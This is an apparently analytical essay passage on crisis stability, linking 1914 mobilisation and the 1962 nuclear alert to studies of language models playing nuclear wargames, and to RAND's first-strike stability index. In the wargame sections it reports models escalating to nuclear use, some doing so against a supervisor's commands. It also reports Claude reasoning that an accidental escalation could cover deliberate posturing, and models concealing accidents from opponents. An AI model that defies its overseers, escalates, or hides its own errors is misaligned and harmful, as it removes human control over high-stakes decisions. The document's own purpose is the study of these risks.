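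This argument depends partly on what changed Bethmann's mind, which is uncertain. Van Evera's lecture notes list several possible causes, including a British warning that reached Berlin at 9:12 p.m. on the 29th. If that warning was decisive, Russia's mobilisation did less for diplomacy than Trachtenberg supposes.

Two other contributors to the forum put the main responsibility on Germany. Dale Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters. Stephen Schuker finds that Germany was the only country where the governing elite, and not just the generals, looked for an excuse to strike first. Bethmann later said that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense" (quoted in Jarausch, 1969, *The Illusion of Limited War*).

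The evidence fits a mixture of these accounts. The leaders knew they were running a serious risk of war, but several did not know what their own plans contained. Sazonov and the Tsar apparently did not realise on 24 and 25 July that partial mobilisation was impossible, and Bethmann did not know about Liège.

If the pressure to move early drove events in 1914, giving every general staff an AI planner whose only rule was never to recommend war would have changed very little. The Russian planner could have recommended the preparatory measures, the partial mobilisation and the general mobilisation, each as a response to a real danger. The French planner could have recommended keeping pace. The German planner could also have recommended mobilisation, under a plan that included the attack on Liège. An auditor who read the full plan would have seen that the attack broke the rule, but one cleared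 to see only what the chancellor saw would have approved the order.

A limit on situations would have had to take effect much earlier, around 25 July, and stop Russia and France from making preparations that weakened Germany's only war plan every day. Russia's leaders would have been reluctant to accept this, because the plan was to defeat France and then Russia.

If the leaders knew what mobilisation meant and chose it, the rule fails in a different way, because it restrains an adviser that does not make the decision. The government can still use the planner's preparations to start a war. It could even make itself look innocent by using a planner that obeys the rule. In the last days of the crisis, leaders on both sides wanted the enemy to appear the aggressor, and Bethmann preferred to let Russia mobilise first. A government could ask such a planner which defensive measures would make the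 other side move first, and the planner could answer without recommending war.

Leaders who wanted war could also switch off a limit on situations, but they would have to do so openly, which might alert ministers who did not share their aims. Trachtenberg's argument also implies that obeying such a limit has a drawback. If only a visible risk of war makes the other side negotiate, a government whose planner may never approach a dangerous posture loses some of its bargaining power.

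### The alert of October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. American forces measure readiness on a scale of defence conditions, or DEFCONs, from 5, the lowest readiness, to 1, which means that war is imminent or under way. Most US forces went to DEFCON 3 that evening. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, then went to DEFCON 2. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* notes that this was the only time in the Cold War that US forces reached that level. Most accounts date the move to 24 October, but Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts it within hours of Kennedy's speech.

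By 24 October, Strategic Air Command had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, with about 2,900 nuclear weapons, according to its own history. Most of the bombers waited on the ground, but 65 were in the air with nuclear weapons aboard at any time. The medium-range B-47s spread out to about forty airfields in the United States, according to a US Department of Defense history. The first ten Minuteman missiles became operational on 27 October, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them working.

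These measures resemble two steps in the earlier example, dispersing bombers (D) and putting missiles on alert (A). The airborne alert partly resembled the third, sending strike forces forward (F), because it kept some bombers closer to their targets. But it also protected those bombers, since a Soviet attack on their bases would have missed them.

Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, shows that the alert ended slowly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, but Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November. The B-47s returned to their home bases on 24 November, and the command resumed its normal DEFCON 4 on 27 November.

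### Standing orders that nobody had put together

A change of DEFCON is one decision, but it triggers many orders that staffs wrote long before. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied their effects in 1962 in a 1985 article, *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found several incidents that could plausibly have caused an accidental detonation or led one side to believe that the other was attacking. Two of them show how orders that were harmless separately could be dangerous together.

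The Air Force tested its long-range missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When the alert began, Strategic Air Command took over the test launchers there, fitted nine missiles with nuclear warheads and aimed them at the Soviet Union and its allies, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. This was a sensible way to add to the force, but one Atlas missile was already waiting for a test flight when DEFCON 3 came into effect, according to a passage by Sagan quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The test went ahead early on 26 October. The missile was unarmed, but an observer who knew about the nine warheads could not have told that it was harmless. Nobody has established that Soviet intelligence saw either the warheads or the launch.

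The second incident came a day later. Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, on a routine flight from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. He lost his way and crossed into Soviet airspace over the far north-east of Siberia. MiG fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down.

Maultsby had fuel for nine hours and 40 minutes, enough for the round trip but not for a detour of 1,000 miles. He shut down his engine and glided. The Alaskan Air Command sent up two F-102 fighters to guide him home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace, according to HistoryNet. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that crews had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones earlier that week, when the squadron went to DEFCON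 3. Sagan concluded that once such fighters were in the air, little except the pilots' discipline controlled the use of their weapons.

Three standing arrangements combined over the Bering Strait: sampling flights continued during the crisis, interceptors carried nuclear missiles at DEFCON 3, and fighters went up to help a lost aircraft or stop an intruder. Each had a good reason, but together they sent nuclear-armed fighters towards Soviet fighters that were chasing an American spy plane, on the same day that a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba. The Air Force could follow Maultsby's route by listening to Soviet air-defence signals, but according to the National Security Archive (2008) it did not tell the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, until the aircraft had left Soviet airspace. Khrushchev later complained that his side could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber,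 "which might push us to a fateful step".

Nobody had reviewed such combinations beforehand, partly because there are so many. A command with 30 standing orders has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three. The Vandenberg incident involved a pair of orders, and the Alaskan one involved three. Most combinations are harmless, and the orders belonged to different organisations, which had no particular reason to read each other's test schedules.

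Software could search these combinations much faster than a staff could, which is an argument for using AI in this work. But it would need all the orders, including those of commands it does not advise, and someone would have to ask it to search them. A planner that recommended only "go to DEFCON 3" would also be recommending the missile swap in Alaska and the warheads at Vandenberg, and an action ban enforced by checking the text of the recommendation would miss both.

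### Why war did not follow

Part of the explanation is that several things had to go wrong at once. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, only one or two safeguards failed in most past nuclear incidents, but failures were routine, and the pressure of a crisis makes it more likely that others will fail too. Over Siberia, it was at least partly luck that the MiGs never reached Maultsby and the F-102 pilots never had to decide whether to fire.

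Luck does not explain why neither government chose to attack during a month of alert. Ellsberg's critical risk, the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, helps explain it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev was deeply worried by the Soviet disadvantage in long-range missiles. If he had struck first, he would still have faced the American bombers already in the air, those on some forty dispersal fields, and many of the missiles. If the Soviet loss would have been 95 from striking first and 100 from being struck first, he would have had reason to strike only if he thought an American attack at least 95% likely. These numbers are invented, but the dispersal and the airborne alert both raised the ratio, a calming effect that the example of Blue and Red left out.

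The armies of 1914 had nothing comparable to a bomber in the air. Germany believed that it could win if it moved first and would lose if Russia completed its mobilisation, so every Russian precaution made waiting more dangerous for Germany without making a German attack look hopeless. In 1962 the United States could hold its alert at the same level. Doing so was expensive and tiring, but no plan would have stopped working if Kennedy had waited another week. Strategic Air Command was still at DEFCON 2 more than three weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, and it had not attacked.

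However, an American force large enough to make a Soviet first strike hopeless also meant that the Americans would suffer less if they struck first. The smaller Soviet force was vulnerable, and the Soviets had some reason to fear losing it. Since the balance of forces did not rule out gaining by going first, peace in 1962 also depended on Kennedy not wanting to use his advantage, and on Khrushchev believing that he didn't.

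The level of the Soviet alert also mattered. On 23 October the Soviet government announced that it was raising the readiness of its forces and postponing some discharges, but historians generally describe its long-range nuclear forces as staying at a much lower level of alert than the American ones. The Americans therefore had no matching Soviet alert to answer with a further step, whereas in 1914 each government had responded to the others within a day or two. If Khrushchev had dispersed his bombers and fuelled his missiles, American warning staff would have had far more to misread, and the incidents at Vandenberg and over Siberia would have happened while Soviet forces were ready to react.

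It is hard to say how much of this restraint was deliberate. The Soviet long-range force was small, and keeping it quiet may have looked safer than an alert that invited an American attack. The restraint did not extend everywhere. According to Vanity Fair, before dawn on 27 October Soviet troops in Cuba moved cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, without Washington's knowledge, to a firing position 15 miles from the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

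The 1962 alert was also one of many. According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), the United States used alerts almost routinely from the Berlin crisis of 1948 to the Korean and Lebanese crises of the 1970s. None led to a nuclear war, so a planner's rule that treated every high alert as unstable would have raised many false alarms. A government used to them would probably soon ignore the rule.

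That record still cannot show that alerts are safe. If there had been twenty serious alerts, all independent and equally dangerous, and none had led to war, the chance of war in each could still have been as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The actual alerts were not equally dangerous, and most met little or no Soviet response. Governments seem to have become more wary of alerts. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, note that states have rarely raised their nuclear alert levels since 1962.

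Counting precautions would be a poor basis for a state constraint, because by that measure the 2,900 nuclear weapons ready in October 1962 look far worse than anything in 1914. It would be better to test whether a posture leaves the opponent a first strike worth making and whether either side loses by waiting. In July 1914 Germany believed that both were true, while in October 1962 the Soviet Union almost certainly believed that it had no first strike worth making. But a planner that applied only these two tests would have approved the 1962 alert without taking into account the test missile at Vandenberg or the nuclear weapons on the fighters in Alaska.

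## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers can't rerun July 1914 or October 1962 with an AI planner, so they have put language models in charge of invented countries, given them a menu of moves and recorded their choices. Runs are inexpensive enough to repeat the same crisis many times. The results provide a good deal of evidence about steps short of a launch, although none of these games models posture as the Blue and Red example does.

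### The experiments of 2024 and what came after

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some form. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasoning they produced cited the advantage of striking first.

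In the same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices, according to the summary in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. Later models did much the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for twelve newer models, among them GPT-4o and o1, and adds that nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's commands. So if an action ban exists only as an instruction to the model, the model may break it. (Software that blocks forbidden recommendations would deal with that particular problem.)

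A short instruction can still reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a simplified version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and asked it to think about de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. Violent escalation fell by more than 80% and posturing by more than 40%, so posturing seems to have fallen less.

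The score gives each action a fixed value, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack, regardless of what else is already in place. It would therefore miss the combined danger of dispersing Blue's bombers (D), alerting its missiles (A) and sending its strike forces forward (F). The supervisor who added up three separate assessments missed this danger for the same reason.

### Payne's tournament

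Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then publicly signaled an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

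The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne had assigned each option a number, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a first tactical nuclear strike was 450, and strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, was 1000.

Strategic nuclear war was rare, but nuclear steps below it were routine. At least one side reached nuclear signalling (125, announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration") in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games, and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions. The mildest option any model chose was returning to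 pre-crisis positions, which was chosen 45 times.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a planner to recommend alerts and deployments as deterrents.

The rules of the game partly explain this, though. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A model that stepped down in response to a nuclear threat therefore gave up territory. A side could also win by launching alone, because the rules counted a launch as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. Unlike Schelling's model, Payne's scoring gives peace no value in itself, so the 25% reflects both the models and the scoring.

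### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2's highest escalation level in each game had a median of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. On the escalation ladder, 175 means deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, while 900 lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing it. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of its games with deadlines.

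Payne suspects that training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but no absolute limit. He cannot prove this because OpenAI does not publish the details. He also concedes that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, a deadline puts a player at a disadvantage if it waits, roughly as the Schlieffen Plan did to Germany in 1914.

The other models also failed to predict the change. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was about one point from outright victory at turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Across the tournament, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too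 low.

Blue would need to estimate Red's fear of attack, which is harder than making these forecasts because Blue never observes that fear. Payne's players saw the opponent's real move at the end of every turn and could correct themselves. Even with that feedback, a long record of restraint misled them when circumstances changed.

### When an error changes the order

Payne also built accidental escalation into the game. Whenever a player chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The player learned that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. These accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

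GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. In one game it chose 950, a final warning in which a country prepares its strategic strike, and the accident moved it up one rung. In the other it chose 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident moved it up three rungs to an attack on cities.

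A ban on choosing 1000 would have changed nothing in either case, because GPT-5.2 obeyed it both times without being asked. An auditor who checked its choices would have found no violation. An auditor who checked outcomes would have found two, and blamed the model for decisions it had not made. (The paper itself shows how easily this happens: several of its footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose 1000, and the main text contradicts them.)

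The ban would have blocked only one action, Gemini's deliberate choice of 1000 on the fourth turn of a game. But if Gemini had then chosen 950, the next rung down, any accident would have led to the same war.

The ladder makes it possible to work out which choices carry this risk:

| Choice | What it means | Highest rung an accident could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 350 |
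| 175 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward | 450 |
| 250 | Nuclear test or remote detonation | 575 |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal | 725 |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 850 |
| 575 | Nuclear attack on a homeland military base | 950 |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | 1000 |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | 1000 |
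| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning | 1000 |

To keep the game out of strategic nuclear war whatever accidents occur, a rule would have to forbid 725, 850 and 950 as well as 1000. Such a rule is a reachability constraint, and the choices it still allows correspond to a safe set. The rule would have blocked both of GPT-5.2's orders.

It would also have permitted a nuclear attack on a military base (575), since no single accident leads from there to 1000. A stricter rule might aim to avoid any nuclear strike. It would then have to forbid the forward deployment of tactical weapons (175), because a three-rung accident turns that deployment into their use. The deployment resembles step F and involves no firing, so a planner that only had to avoid recommending strikes could recommend it freely.

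Claude made strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games but never reached 1000, which Payne describes as a red line. This probably took some luck as well as restraint, because an accident of two or three rungs from 850 ends in strategic nuclear war. If the chance of an accident is 10% and all three sizes of accident are equally likely, each turn at 850 has a 6.7% chance of ending in strategic war. Over ten such turns, in any number of games, the chance of at least one strategic war is about 50%.

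These accident rates are invented, and a real chain of command presumably garbles far fewer orders. Real errors also don't move events up an escalation ladder in even steps. For example, the 1962 Vandenberg test launch went exactly as its crew intended, but it was dangerous because an observer might have misread it.

The tournament is more realistic on that point. The prompts invited models to tell the opponent about an accident, but none did. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Opponents attributed accidents to the other side's character. Keeping quiet about an error does not violate a ban on actions, because such a ban only forbids harmful steps and cannot require helpful ones. A rule about situations could at least require the planner to get out of a situation in which the opponent has just seen an escalation that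 the planner's side did not order.

### Tests with a single decision

Payne ran a few long games, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models many separate multiple-choice questions. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, which is building the Thunderforge planning system. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team then varied the wording and the country that the model advised to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

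The models had five escalation options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together the two nuclear options made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models.

A filter that blocked recommendations of nuclear use would therefore remove very few answers and leave the threats in place. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, states that AI should not make nuclear decisions, a position with about the same scope as the legal launch bans. The benchmark exists because models may still influence those decisions through the options they present to people.

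The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single test in which a planner avoids nuclear options is therefore weak grounds for approving it. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different doctrines. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect than the choice of country, at most 8.3 percentage points.

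*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found a larger effect of nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This is a blogger's experiment with a single dilemma, but it suggests that nationality still affects some newer models' decisions.

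The language of a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a board game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. Each model decided only the last of ten rounds, 30 times in each of four languages and three situations: losing, level, and comfortably ahead.

When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When it was far ahead and had no need to launch, it still launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, when the model was far ahead, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in every language.

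GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. In Payne's tournament, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but never chose strategic war. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93% of runs regardless of the language. The prompt probably contributed much to this last result, because it told the model that this was the final round, that its leaders expected a win and that launching carried no risk. A developer could make GPT-5.2 appear either restrained or reckless by choosing which test to use.

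### What the games leave out

Blue's three steps are dangerous because they stay in effect. Bombers dispersed on Monday are still dispersed on Thursday, when the missiles go on alert. In Payne's game, a player picks one rung of the ladder each turn. Territory, losses and memories of the opponent carry over, but players don't build up a posture from separate steps. No option disperses forces to protect them, and how well each side's arsenal would survive an attack is part of its description from the start. The ladder has rungs that resemble F and arguably A, but none that resembles D.

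Touchent's game bears even less on the problem. The nuclear weapons must be armed in a separate step before a launch, but this has already happened in round nine, as part of a history that the model cannot change. The benchmark lets the model choose threats or uses of force, but not alerts or deployments.

One moment in Payne's tournament comes close, when Gemini deliberately launched in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Gemini explained that the opponent had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row and seemed to be hiding its last preparations. One would expect Red to reason this way. But Gemini also cited the opponent's growing use of nuclear weapons, which went well beyond permitted steps. The prompt also already contained the claim that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate", so nobody can tell how much the opponent's moves added to the incentive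 to strike.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

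League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game may cause the escalation more than any disposition in the models does. If they are right, a planner's stated objective deserves as much attention as its list of forbidden actions. They admit that their evidence is thin. They ran each of three cases only a few times, in a game that differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation, that models learn from a literature with much more about threats and resolve than about backing down.

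Panda and Reddie also object that such games produce data about language models and very little about how people would behave in a crisis. Data on what models recommend is still useful for a study of AI planners, because Blue's planner may well be a language model. But Red's leaders are people, and a model is a doubtful stand-in for them. It may not even respond to the situation it is given. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

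Newer versions have already replaced the models that Payne tested, and 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no game of this kind should inform military planning without an auditable safety case, and that the proper use of such games today is to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. Payne's accident rule suits that purpose well, because a single game can show that a ban may fail even when the model obeys it.

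No published study appears to measure how much reason an opponent has to strike after a planner has taken only permitted steps. The closest may be *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. Some models produced arguments for attacking first as a precaution, much as Schelling's householder and burglar might, and letting the models communicate made mutual first strikes less common. But the players had no options between attacking and doing nothing, so neither could frighten the other by preparing to attack.

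The missing experiment would not be expensive. One model would plan for Blue, with every use of force forbidden and everything else allowed. A second model, with no access to Blue's reasoning, would play Red. It would see the resulting posture, estimate the chance of a Blue attack and decide whether to strike first. D, A and F can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible postures, so 30 runs of each, the number Touchent used, would total 240. Comparing the full posture with each pair would show whether the last step does more harm when combined with the other two than alone. Red's answers would still come from a model, so human experts could judge the same eight postures as a check. If different postures alarmed the experts, Blue should not rely on a language model to predict what Red fears.

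## RAND's first-strike stability index

Any rule that keeps Blue's planner out of dangerous postures has to define which postures are dangerous. In the late 1980s, RAND Corporation analysts tried to define this for the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union. They scored each pair of postures from 0 to 1 on a first-strike stability index. A low score meant that at least one side could avoid a lot of damage by striking first.

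Glenn Kent, the retired Air Force general who led the work, had been thinking about the problem since the early 1960s, when Schelling got him a place in an arms control seminar at Harvard. His RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), describes a proposal he criticized there. Each superpower would keep its mobile missiles inside a 50-by-50-kilometre square, where the other could easily check on them. Kent assumed that each side wanted 300 missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile would destroy everything in an area of 3.5 square kilometres.

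If both sides deployed 700 missiles, 37.5%, or about 263, would survive on each side. Deploying fewer would leave fewer survivors, and deploying more wouldn't help because each side would also face more attacking missiles. No equal deployment would leave each side with its 300 survivors. But if the area grew by a fifth, to 3,000 square kilometres, deploying 800 missiles each would leave about 314 survivors on each side.

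### From weapons to an index

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) set out a way to compare striking first with being struck first, for both sides at once. Leaders might make this comparison in a crisis, so Kent thought defence planners' usual test of deterrence was wrong for that situation. That test compared what the Soviet Union would lose in a war with losing nothing if it stayed at peace.

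They first calculated how many weapons each side would have left after one of them attacked the other's forces. The attacker would hit the easiest targets first, starting with submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos. They plotted the results on a graph and shaded "keep-out zones" where an attack would leave the victim with little to retaliate with. These zones are a state constraint in graphical form. Their boundaries were only notional, though, and Kent and Thaler replaced them with an index in a 1989 report.

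RAND's analysts converted the remaining weapons into damage, measured as a share of what a country values (its people, industry, leadership and some of its military forces). The first few hundred weapons do the most harm, and later ones add less. The analysts estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy 80% of what the United States valued but only about 55% of what the Soviet Union valued, because American assets were more concentrated.

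Each side's cost of war is then:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

The cost to each side equals the damage it suffers, minus 0.3 times the damage it inflicts, plus 0.3. The weight of 0.3 means that each side cares more about limiting its own damage than about damaging the other. If both sides lose 70% of what they value, for example, the cost to each is 0.7 − (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.3 = 0.79. The added 0.3 keeps the cost from falling below zero, which would count war as a benefit.

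For each side, Kent and Thaler divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second. The index is the product of the two results:

index = (US cost first ÷ US cost second) × (Soviet cost first ÷ Soviet cost second)

The index is 1 if striking first would not reduce either side's losses, and 0 if either side could strike first without any loss.

Each ratio in this formula is a critical risk in Ellsberg's sense, so the index is the product of the two sides' critical risks. It has no term for how likely either side thinks an attack is (*p* in the example of Blue and Red).

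Multiplying the ratios also hides which side has more reason to strike first. Two ratios of 0.5 give an index of 0.25, and so do ratios of 0.25 and 1. In the first case, each side has reason to strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely, while in the second, one side has reason to strike at anything above 25%. Blue's planner would do better to look at Red's ratio separately.

### Two invented postures

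Suppose two identical countries have forces that would mostly survive an attack. Whichever attacks first suffers damage of 0.80, and the other suffers 0.85. If both countries instead leave their forces exposed, the attacker destroys most of the other's weapons before they can be used and suffers only 0.40.

| Forces | Order | Damage suffered | Damage inflicted | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
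| Survivable | First | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| Survivable | Second | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.910 |
| Exposed | First | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.445 |
| Exposed | Second | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.030 |

With survivable forces, each side's ratio is 0.845 ÷ 0.910, or about 0.93, and the index is about 0.86. With exposed forces, each ratio is about 0.43 and the index falls to 0.19. Striking first would make sense for a country with survivable forces only if it were 93% sure of being attacked, compared with 43% for a country with exposed forces.

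The weight of 0.3 was a judgement, but changing it makes little difference here. A weight of 0 gives indices of 0.89 and 0.22, and a weight of 1 gives 0.82 and 0.14. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a Los Alamos National Laboratory note, also found that the weight had little effect in a similar model.

The choice of measure matters more. Canavan reports that some Russian analyses looked only at the cost of going second, and that their results strongly disagreed with those from the American ratio. In the table, that cost rises only from 0.91 to 1.03 when the forces become exposed, while the index falls by more than three quarters. Two governments could therefore each carefully define a dangerous posture and still disagree about which postures are dangerous.

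### What RAND found about posture and alerts

Kent and colleagues concluded that the American and Soviet forces of the time were fairly stable. They also concluded that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and their posture had more effect than the totals. For example, a treaty that banned mobile missiles, or that cut the number of missile submarines without raising the share at sea, would leave each side with fewer weapons that could survive an attack.

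They also noticed that some kinds of cheating would be stabilising. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could target them. They decided not to emphasise this finding.

The RAND team's advice on alerts conflicts with the Blue and Red example. According to Kent's RAND memoir, sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their bases and putting more bombers on alert all improved stability, because they made a first strike less effective. The team recommended that leaders on both sides come to see such steps as stabilising when taken early in a crisis. By this measure, dispersing Blue's bombers (D) and readying its missiles (A) would probably both improve stability.

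But the index has no term for the alarm that these steps cause, so it could hardly have shown anything else. Kent acknowledged this. He distinguished first-strike stability, which depends only on forces and their posture, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misread intentions. He did not think anyone could quantify crisis stability. So the advice on alerts holds only if the protection outweighs the alarm.

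In a scenario set in 2041 and published by the Hudson Institute, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich imagines Pakistan readying its nuclear forces and India responding, which sets off a race to mobilise among the United States, China and Russia.

Kent preferred forces that are survivable every day to forces that need an order in a crisis to become survivable. This avoids much of the difficulty, because if Blue kept its bombers on thirty airfields all year, they would be protected without Blue sending a new signal in a crisis. Blue would, however, have to pay for all thirty airfields year-round.

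### Why missile defences can make things worse

In the 1980s, supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative argued that its planned nationwide missile defences would make nuclear war less likely. Kent and DeValk tested this claim with invented but plausible forces, giving each side defences able to stop 3,800 warheads.

If the Soviet Union struck first, 5,000 of its warheads would be accurate enough to attack American silos, and 1,200 would get through. The United States would have 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and Soviet defences could stop them all. If the United States struck first, it would have only 1,500 suitable warheads, and none would get through. The Soviet Union could then retaliate with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 would get through. The Soviet Union could therefore escape missile attack only if it struck first, which Kent called "conditional survival".

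Defences that are too weak to stop a full attack may still be strong enough to stop what remains after a first strike. The index therefore dropped into what Kent called a "sinkhole" when both sides had moderate defences, and recovered when both had very strong ones. A senior official of the defence programme, shown the chart by Kent, pointed near the lowest part and said, "This is where we want to be."

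The index also stayed high when only one side had strong defences. The undefended side would suffer terribly whether or not it struck first, and the defended side would suffer little either way, so neither gained much from going first. A high index therefore calls for caution, because it can describe a situation in which one side could attack with little harm to itself and is held back only by the assumption that war brings no benefit.

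Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability if the two superpowers built them in competition. They thought a smaller system might handle accidental launches or attacks by other countries without eroding stability, but the first phase of the American plan seemed to be larger than that.

The same dispute has returned with Golden Dome, the defence of the US homeland that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan in January 2025. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues that defences are stabilising because they make an enemy's attack less likely to succeed. He acknowledges the argument that they also protect a country that strikes first, but replies that the United States held a large nuclear advantage early in the Cold War and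 never used it. That is decent evidence about American intentions, but it doesn't settle what Moscow or Beijing would believe in a crisis, and their beliefs are what would give them reason to strike.

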